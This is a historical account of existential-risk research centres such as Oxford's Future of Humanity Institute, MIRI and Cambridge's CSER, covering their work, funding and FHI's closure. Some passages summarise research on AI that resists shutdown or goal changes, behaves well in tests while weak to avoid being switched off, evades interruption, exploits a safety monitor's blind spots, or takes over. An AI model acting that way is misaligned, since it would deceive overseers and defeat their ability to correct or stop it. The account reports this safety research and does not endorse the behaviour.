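In 2014 Bostrom argued that a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work would probably determine humanity's future, and that without special precautions the result would be disaster. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that machines with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things, such as staying switched on, preventing changes to their goals and acquiring resources. A machine that improved itself quickly enough might become too powerful for anyone to stop. It might also behave well while it was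 weak to avoid being shut down, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom concluded that people had to learn how to control such a machine before they built the first one, because they might not get a second attempt.

The orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent machine need not be kind, but not that the machines people build will have harmful goals. Bostrom expected trouble by default because a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to build into a machine than anything people value. How far this applies to systems that learn from examples is still disputed.

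Baum told Ough that the picture of a single machine that breaks out and takes over had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many separate systems. He thought it harsh, though, to call the picture a mistake. Drexler had made a similar criticism while at the institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that companies could get superhuman results from a collection of specialised services, none of which would need long-term goals. This described the first popular language models quite well. AI companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which is closer to what Bostrom imagined.

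*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, as did Sam Altman, who was then running a programme for start-ups in California. In 2015 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, the book may have sped up the development of the technology it warned about, but nobody can tell by how much.

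### Technical research

Many AI engineers doubted that AI safety was a real science. The institute's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences, where engineers could check their work.

One problem they studied was how to interrupt a machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for stacking boxes, and its supervisor sometimes stops it when it goes outside. A robot that learns from experience may start to avoid the supervisor because it earns fewer points near him. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, showed that one common learning method already prevents this, because it estimates the value of each action as if nobody will interrupt later, and that another needs only a small change to do the same.

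In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Owain Evans and two colleagues tested a way for an AI to learn without making even one disastrous mistake. A person watched an AI play Atari video games for about four hours and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing in a particular way. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person and take over the blocking. This program prevented every catastrophe that was easy to recognise. It prevented many but not all of the more complicated ones, partly because the AI found situations that the program misjudged. The study was a modest early experiment on a problem that people had mostly discussed in theory.

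### AI governance

Even a complete solution to technical safety would help only if companies and governments used it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled why they might not. In their model, each team racing to build AI has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care finishes first. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its level of care.

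Suppose team A has a skill of 1.5 and team B a skill of 1.2. If both take full care, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 and its AI is safe. But B could overtake A by cutting its care to 0.6, which would raise its score to 0.6. A could then cut its own care to 0.8 and win by 0.7 to 0.6, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that taking a little less care would put it ahead. The model leaves out regulation and customers who might prefer a safer product, so it gives a reason to worry about races but does not show how any real one will go.

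Bostrom also asked how open AI developers should be about their methods. Openness lets more groups contribute and keeps one company from getting too far ahead, but it can spread dangerous abilities. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas had described a related problem as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that ten laboratories know a method that ought to stay secret, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is:

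1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Even if every laboratory means well and is right 95 percent of the time, the secret has only a 60 percent chance of being kept. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone.

In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the institute and set up its Governance of AI Program to study how laws, companies and international agreements should direct the development of AI. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's abilities in AI that corrected several common beliefs about its rivalry with the United States. The institute also organised a workshop on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, which led to a widely read report in 2018. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever grew to a sizeable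 share of the world economy.

The programme became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administration had imposed.

### How the money shaped the work

Sandberg says that 60 percent of the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, then gave far more:

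| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million |

The Martin School, Amlin and the private donors together gave about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Sandberg's percentages seem to leave out two grants from the middle of the decade. The European Research Council gave €2 million for research on decisions under deep uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave the Oxford institute's researchers $1.8 million from an AI safety fund that Musk had paid for.

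The Martin School's second grant paid for a programme on the long-range effects of technology, which Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* says he directed from 2011 to 2014. The programme brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised much of the work on AI conferences. It also led to the famous estimate by the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment.

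Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were all making the same mistake, since they relied on a few shared computer models to estimate losses from hurricanes and floods. If ten insurers used ten independent models, each with a 5 percent chance of badly underestimating a flood, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten trillion. If they shared one model, the chance would be 5 percent. The institute's researchers already worried about faulty models in safety reports, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg still thought the subject "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it to another group at Oxford.

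Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for less in return. It spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It first gave the institute money in 2016, for work on biological risks. In 2017 it gave £1.6 million for general support, part of which went to the governance programme.

The next award was the largest in the history of the philosophy faculty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). It included £6 million at the start, with more to follow for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists AI governance, biosecurity and a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt as the largest parts. The training programme became the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute to explore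 its subjects. The award also paid for up to eight doctoral students.

This was the flexible funding that the institute had wanted in its early years. But most of the new work required new people, and part of the 2018 award depended on finding them. The institute could hire only through the university, so the grant made it more dependent on a faculty with which it had a poor relationship.

### The hiring freeze

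Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, not counting interns and visitors, and desks filled Littlegate House. In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, three times his estimate for engineered pandemics.

The philosophy faculty froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute starting in 2020, according to the statement the institute left on its website. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiations. According to Sandberg, the freeze left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent.

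The institute and the university had been irritating each other for years. The institute's administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. One small grant had taken that many to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university criticized the staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills.

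Some of the delays mattered more. In the first months of the pandemic, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and attracted 10,000 users a day. He wanted to expand it to warn the world about a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. The university found it too hard to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

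The institute asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In his resignation letter in August 2021, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of good relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

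By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Open Philanthropy's page also lists a later grant of $400,000 for the institute's administrative costs, paid through a charity outside the university.

### The old email

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, the critic who later co-wrote a history of the field with Beard, had found an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropian list in 1996. In it Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while discussing how others would hear the claim. He published the email himself on 9 January with an apology in which he called it "disgusting".

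His apology made things worse. In it, he wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care causes some differences in ability, and that it was outside his expertise to say whether genes also play a part. Some of his staff thought this insensitive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a repost of a Guardian story.

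The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He went back to work, but a few months later the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told the AI researcher Lewis Hammond that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. The university closed the institute on 16 April.

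### Why the university closed it

The university has said little about why it closed the institute. It told Ough that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it had decided on the closure after such a review. It also recognised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it did not have the capacity to run the institute.

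The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and the dates support at least part of this. An organisation that cannot hire or raise money will shrink, and the institute was shrinking more than two years before the email became public. When its staff listed the things most likely to destroy the institute in 2019, many of them named some kind of trouble with the administration. This does not explain why the faculty acted as it did. Several former members believed it wanted to stifle their work, and some suspected it of sabotaging a plan to move the institute to the physics faculty, but they had no direct evidence. The chair of the faculty declined to give Ough an interview, so nearly all the testimony comes from one side. The magazine that published Ough's article also receives money from Open Philanthropy.

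The staff's admissions of failure are more convincing because the staff had no reason to invent them. Sandberg writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. He also thinks it kept working informally after it had grown too large for that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, was still open when FHI closed, which suggests that the subject alone was not the problem.

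Growth probably made all of this worse. The LessWrong post *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* quotes a passage in which Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole. One reader, citing gossip, commented that the university disliked the hiring of so many junior people for the governance and scholars programmes. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story.

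The link between the email and the closure is weaker. The email cannot have caused a freeze that began in 2020, and the investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with its decision. He is the only source for this, though Oxford has not contradicted him. But his suspension left the institute without a director for about seven months when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it, and the scandal must have made it less attractive to any other faculty or college. The bankruptcy in late 2022 of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to give large sums to this kind of research, also hurt the institute's reputation, but nobody has produced evidence that it influenced the university.

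At a gathering in an Oxford pub after the institute closed, Ord called the closure "overdetermined". Both sides contributed to the quarrel over administration, which explains most of the closure. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

Some opponents of enhancement were pleased that the institute closed. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* described the institute's interests, including genetic enhancement, transhumanism and effective altruism, as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". Some critics still saw enhancement as central to the institute fourteen years after it had stopped being a priority there.

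### After Oxford

Sandberg wrote *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) on the day he handed in his laptop, and in it he likened losing the laptop to losing part of his mind. He has since joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Bostrom left the university and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is the principal researcher. He told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

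Most of the others have continued to work on AI. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler works on AI strategy. By 2025 Ord had joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no connection with the university. Dozens of former members work for AI companies, think tanks and governments. Within four months of the closure, the philosophy faculty announced a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff.

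The Centre for the Governance of AI remains the institute's most direct successor. The institute's influence on the technology itself is harder to trace. Jan Leike, who had spent time there, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the AI then trains to get high scores from that program. Every major language model came to rely on it. Leike and his co-authors did this work at DeepMind and OpenAI, so the institute can take credit only for supporting one of the inventors early on.

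The institute has a better claim to TruthfulQA, a test that Owain Evans and two colleagues created in 2021. Its 817 questions are ones that many people answer wrongly because of a common myth, such as what happens if you break a mirror. People answered truthfully 94 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best AI model of the day. The largest models generally did worst, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write.

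## 2011–2026: Cambridge and the other research centres

By the end of 2012, three groups besides Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were studying human extinction. One was older than FHI, and two were outside any university. Each had a different idea of whom it needed to convince.

### Two institutes outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to speed up the arrival of AI, but came to believe that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute concentrated on that problem after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005. In 2006 it started a public conference, the Singularity Summit, with Stanford University and the investor Peter Thiel. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

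The institute sold its name and the summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the next decade it mostly did mathematical research on how to control advanced AI. Open Philanthropy became a large funder, granting it $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's leaders then lost confidence that this research would succeed in time. In January 2024 they announced that they now prioritised policy and public communication, and they called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

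Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, in 2011. According to GCRI, Baum, who had reviewed Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, met Barrett at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. Baum was a geographer who worked on climate policy, and Barrett went on to work on terrorism risk. GCRI gets its money from grants, donations and some consulting.

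The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has a narrower focus than its name may suggest. Baum (2015) told effective altruists that it concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic's loose standard for a global catastrophe, by contrast, includes the 1918 influenza.

Risk analysts ask how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and whether a remedy would create dangers of its own. For example, a nuclear explosive might push an asteroid off course, but keeping such explosives ready could make war more likely. Baum published an analysis of that trade-off in 2019. In 2013, he and his colleagues studied a "double catastrophe" in which governments cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or pandemic then stops the flights. The particles would fall out within a few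 years, and the warming they had masked would follow rapidly, when the survivors were least able to cope with it.

The field was so small in these years that a few people could influence where its money went. The first investigation of global catastrophic risk by GiveWell, the American charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, was "rather cursory" and consisted mainly of conversations with Baum and with Carl Shulman of FHI.

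GCRI is still active, but Baum (2026) now writes on his website that experts like him have contributed to the decline of American democracy by giving neutral advice directly to officials and leaving citizens out. He now studies how citizens organise, and cites the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control as a success. MIRI and GCRI have thus both turned from experts towards the public, although Baum thinks an imminent AI takeover is unlikely and Yudkowsky expects one to kill everyone.

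### The Cambridge centre

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had shared a taxi in Denmark with Price, a philosopher, and told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and he recalls in *My Route to Existential Risk* that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear weapons. Price later introduced Tallinn to Rees.

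Tallinn worried most about AI and Rees about biotechnology. Price was also interested in why respectable scholars avoided the subject. He thought that if a risk was real, its reputation as science fiction added to the danger by keeping serious people from examining it. He hoped that Cambridge's name would help counter that reputation. He compared the position AI might put humanity in to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people have changed the gorillas' surroundings to suit themselves, without any hostility towards them.

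The Long Now Foundation's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* reproduces the founders' first list of dangers: AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. The first three had also ranked high in FHI's 2008 survey, which left out climate change. The founders' list omitted nuclear war, presumably because they were looking for new dangers. A writer for BioEdge, the bioethics newsletter, mocked the project's gloom but said that it "could be the biggest bioethics question of all".

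Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). At Oxford he had managed research programmes on emerging technologies and catastrophe modelling, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. CSER remained small for almost three years. It had famous advisers, including Stephen Hawking, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page.

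The money came from several sources. The University of Cambridge's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, a 2021 report on its philosophy research, lists two grants from the Templeton World Charity Foundation worth £3.1 million, £669,000 from Cambridge's own Isaac Newton Trust, and £4.8 million in donations. These total about £8.6 million, some of it for later years. By comparison, a single Open Philanthropy award to FHI in 2018 was worth up to £13.3 million. Cambridge also wrote that CSER, with almost 20 researchers, was by then larger than FHI. This is doubtful, since FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, though it had begun to shrink by 2021.

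### From extinction to fragile systems

In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh defined existential risk almost as Bostrom had. But CSER's stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". This excludes a permanent halt to technology, which Bostrom counted as an existential disaster, and includes a collapse from which civilisation recovers three centuries later, which he did not. A scholar with no interest in posthumans could therefore work comfortably at CSER, as Rees did.

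By early 2020 the centre had four research areas: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and managing extreme technological risk in general. Beard and Bronson write that many of the field's institutes grew out of the view that humanity needs transformative technology to reach a safer future, but must learn to develop it safely. Researchers have since drawn on disaster studies, security studies and the study of global systems, and did much of this work at Cambridge.

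In 2018, Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophes by which vital system they would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. Bostrom and Cirkovic's book had grouped them by cause. A huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war are similar under the 2018 scheme because both would damage the food supply.

Studying systems also reveals dangers that a list of causes leaves out. In 2021 Lara Mani, a volcanologist at CSER, and two colleagues pointed out that a moderate eruption in the wrong place could do worldwide harm. It would be far too small to cool the planet for years, but it might close the Strait of Malacca, one of the busiest shipping routes, or cut the undersea cables that carry most international data. Moderate eruptions happen much more often than ones like Toba, and the danger they pose depends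 on how much trade and communication people have routed past volcanoes.

The centre also tried to improve on questionnaires like the one FHI had passed round in 2008. In structured expert elicitation, experts typically give their estimates separately, compare reasons, and then estimate again in private, so that the most senior or talkative person has less influence. This reduces some biases, but the estimates are still limited by what the experts know. CSER used a similar exercise to choose 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and its researchers presented the results at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in 2017.

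### What CSER changed

Every few years, panels grade British universities on their research, including its effects outside academia, and each university's public funding depends partly on its grades. Cambridge therefore had a strong incentive to present CSER's influence favourably in *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 assessment. Six of the case study's twelve pieces of supporting evidence are testimonials, mostly from people who had worked with the centre. One came from the president of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded.

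| Claimed effect | Evidence that Cambridge cites | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A group in the British Parliament for future generations | A 2018 paper that recommended one; a testimonial from its coordinator | Well |
| A draft Future Generations Bill | A testimonial from Lord Bird, who led the campaign | Partly: Wales had passed a similar law in 2015 |
| The European Commission's White Paper on AI | A copy of CSER's advice | Poorly: this shows only that CSER gave advice |
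| A Finnish government report on existential risk | A testimonial from a professor in Finland | Partly: mainly Oxford researchers wrote the report |
| Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment | The encyclical | Poorly |
| OpenAI's decision to delay publishing some results in 2019 | A testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition | Partly |

The parliamentary group is the best-documented case. CSER researchers helped to set it up with members of several parties and hosted its secretariat for the first year. The group later held events and began an inquiry into long-term policy. Such groups have no formal powers, so its existence is little evidence that any policy changed.

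The claim about the encyclical rests on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's board. He co-organised a Vatican workshop in May 2014 and urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. His efforts may well have mattered, but the encyclical is dated May 2015, four months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work. The credit belongs to Dasgupta rather than CSER, because he would have had the Vatican's attention without the centre.

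CSER and FHI led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A House of Lords committee and an American government partnership both cited the report. Its influence on OpenAI is harder to judge. In early 2019 the company held back the full version of a language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse, and released it in stages. But OpenAI employees had helped write the report, so the company may have been following its own staff's advice, and it may also have influenced the universities.

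CSER's researchers also spoke at United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons and wrote two reports on how governments manage catastrophic risk, which a Swedish foundation had commissioned. The records show that people in power were willing to listen to the centre, but not that the chance of a catastrophe has fallen, which would be nearly impossible to demonstrate.

CSER is still open and has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. Its director in mid-2026 was S. M. Amadae, according to the institute's page *Professor S. M. Amadae*. Its remit is still human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Some of its own researchers have criticised the field's assumptions.

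### Three later centres

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also planned the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It covered all of AI's effects, so its researchers might study algorithmic discrimination or compare the abilities of machines and animals. The grant period ends in 2026. In the middle of that year, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* still listed CFI under the same name, with a remit that included consciousness, automated warfare and democracy.

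The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The course's teachers, infectious disease specialist Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science, founded SERI in 2020 inside Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), with some funding from Open Philanthropy. It ran reading groups, conferences and summer research placements, some of them with FHI. In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, Founders Pledge acknowledged that SERI's impact would be slow and hard to measure, because students may not be able to do much about extinction for many years. SERI was still active in April 2026, when it held a symposium on emerging technologies.

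Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was the most conventionally academic of these centres. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI closed. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it first, followed by the economist Eva Vivalt. Its researchers asked how someone who wants to do the most good, counting everyone impartially, should choose among causes. They published in leading philosophy and economics journals.

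### What a home does to a subject

| Centre | Home | Main sources of money | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | None | Private donors, Open Philanthropy | AI researchers, now the public |
| GCRI | None | Grants, donations, consulting | Officials, now also citizens |
| CSER | A humanities research centre, now a technology institute | Templeton, private donors | Policymakers and scholars |
| CFI | Philosophy and the history of science | Leverhulme Trust | Scholars, AI developers, policymakers |
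| GPI | Philosophy | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Philosophers and economists |
| SERI | A security policy centre | Open Philanthropy, Stanford | Students and security experts |

Greaves had explained that young philosophers avoid practical questions about extinction because philosophers tend to regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding. GPI's publications fit her description, with dozens of papers on how to value future people and whether to act on tiny probabilities, a few on asteroids or climate change, and none with a pandemic in the title. GPI's philosophers benefited from having to satisfy referees who did not share their concerns. Several, including Teruji Thomas with his paper on the anthropic shadow, became known for finding faults in arguments popular in the field.

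CISAC deals with arms control and military strategy, and SERI's events reflect that focus. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) lists Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Russia, and sessions on weapons of mass destruction and on AI and geopolitics. It lists no talks on the moral value of the far future. Experts on deterrence can discuss extinction usefully without settling how much the far future matters.

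CSER developed within Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which has no discipline of its own, so CSER could hire a volcanologist or a lawyer more easily than FHI could within a philosophy faculty. But when Cambridge submitted CSER's work for assessment under philosophy, it had to attribute the results to philosophical research, though much of the work concerned parliamentary procedure and computer security. While at CSER, the philosopher Adrian Currie argued that studying existential risk requires creative research, which the usual scientific career does little to reward.

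MIRI and GCRI did not have to answer to university departments. No faculty would have let a research group drop most of its research and campaign for an international ban, as MIRI did. Their independence also meant that few outsiders had to review MIRI's work before publication, and that GCRI stayed small.

### One danger, three treatments

An engineered virus that might kill everyone was on almost every centre's list.

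A philosopher asks how much it is worth paying to avoid it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which GPI lists among its publications, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that an American programme would cost $20 billion and lower the chance of such a pandemic by one in 100,000. With 340 million Americans alive, it would save 3,400 of them on average. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so the benefit is:

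3,400 × $10 million = $34 billion

The benefits to people in the country are enough to justify the programme's price, though they would not justify $100 billion. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate also count, the same reduction in risk is worth 10¹¹ lives, and almost any price looks reasonable, even one that would ruin everyone now living. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot act on that argument and does not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do.

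A risk analyst is more likely to ask who would survive. Baum worked on refuges, places where a group could live cut off from everyone else. A 2015 paper set out what a sealed refuge would need, including a way for an underground shelter to get rid of its heat. After two years of COVID-19, Baum and his co-author concluded that China and Western Australia had shown that much larger refuges could work. Western Australia kept its border largely closed until March 2022, by which time nearly all its adults had received a vaccine. The field seldom has real-world evidence like this, but an engineered virus might be a harder test, because if it spread for weeks before anyone felt ill, it could already be inside when the border closed.

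Speakers at SERI's 2026 symposium discussed the politics and economics of biodefence, and then equipment. SecureBio looks for new germs in sewage, SafeTraces tests how well a building's ventilation removes germs from the air, and Blueprint Biosecurity promotes better masks and germ-killing light. These measures work against both influenza and engineered viruses, so an official can fund them without believing that extinction is likely.

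The three approaches can rank the same precaution very differently. Western Australia has about three million people, less than 0.04 percent of the world's population. If a virus killed everyone else, a perfect refuge there would have saved only that share. An early warning that stopped the outbreak would have saved nearly everyone, so a health ministry would sensibly buy sewage monitoring first. A refuge becomes a high priority only for someone who thinks the survival of the species has value far beyond the survivors' own lives. GPI's philosophers worked on whether it does, a question that risk analysts and security experts cannot answer with data.

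### AI research leaves the universities

University centres could contribute to pandemic policy because much of the science is public. The most important evidence about AI, however, is often available only inside a company. Outside researchers can study a model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test it before release. To train a comparable model, they would need more computing power than any philosophy faculty could afford.

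Governments have more money and more influence with developers than the research centres do. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million, more than ten times what CSER had raised in its first eight years. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, many of them from the circles around FHI and MIRI.

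Most technical research on AI risk probably now takes place in companies, government institutes and the non-profits that work closely with them. Nobody has a reliable count, partly because companies often give the same people both safety research and product work. Independent groups still do much of the work on laws and institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025, according to its annual report. That team is about as large as CSER was in 2021, but it covers only part of one of CSER's four subjects.

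The move gave researchers better evidence but made them less independent. A company decides which of its findings to publish, and it can lose money if they are alarming. A professor at Cambridge or an analyst at GCRI has no such conflict, but usually has to wait until a model is released to study it. In July 2024 Baum published a framework of seven conditions that a language model would have to meet to take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on all seven. Developers have replaced those models several times since, and they can assess the next one in this way months before Baum can.

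## Disputes about the field's values, and what its publications show

By 2020, people who studied existential risk disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. Some feared that humanity would never reach technological maturity, others that the future would contain less value than it could, and a growing number mainly wanted to stop disasters from killing huge numbers of people. Some of the harshest criticism came from inside the field, and part of it can now be checked against a count of the field's publications.

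### Three overlapping waves

Beard and Torres sort the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves" with different values, methods and definitions of existential risk. Later waves didn't replace earlier ones, and many scholars have worked in more than one.

The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which defined existential risk as a loss of potential. This wave combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being they contain, so that adding happy people makes the world better. Researchers studied dangers one cause at a time. They also drew conclusions from the mere fact that they themselves existed, as in the doomsday argument. In his similar simulation argument of 2003, Bostrom concluded that either civilisations like this one nearly always die out before they can simulate whole worlds of conscious people, or those that survive choose not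 to, or people today are almost certainly living in a simulation. Evidence that people are not living in a simulation would therefore make early extinction more likely. Outsiders have mostly been sceptical of this kind of reasoning.

The second wave came from effective altruism. In 2009 Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, at first mostly to fight poverty and disease. Some members then reasoned that if everyone counts equally, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, they could help the most people by improving the distant future. This is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and it does not require caring about posthumans.

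Effective altruists compare problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are, so a smaller danger can deserve more money than a larger one if hardly anyone is working on it. Beard and Torres think this explains why many effective altruists chose AI over nuclear war or climate change, even those who did not consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave this wave its own definition of an existential catastrophe, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. That value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. The definition differs from Bostrom's if, for example, a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 90 percent chance of lasting for ever, but by luck falls after a century. There was no existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity kept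 its potential, but there was one by the newer definition on the day of the takeover, because people could then expect far less from the future. The researchers of this wave relied on subjective probabilities from surveys, simple models and their own best guesses.

The third wave grew at Cambridge and among disaster researchers and environmental scientists. Its members usually define catastrophe more loosely, for example as the death of a tenth of humanity, and share no single moral theory. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, then at the University of Copenhagen, distinguished a hazard, such as a huge eruption, from a vulnerability, such as farming that fails without sunlight. Exposure, in this case the worldwide dimming of the sun, connects the two. On this account, a modest hazard can ruin a society that is vulnerable enough.

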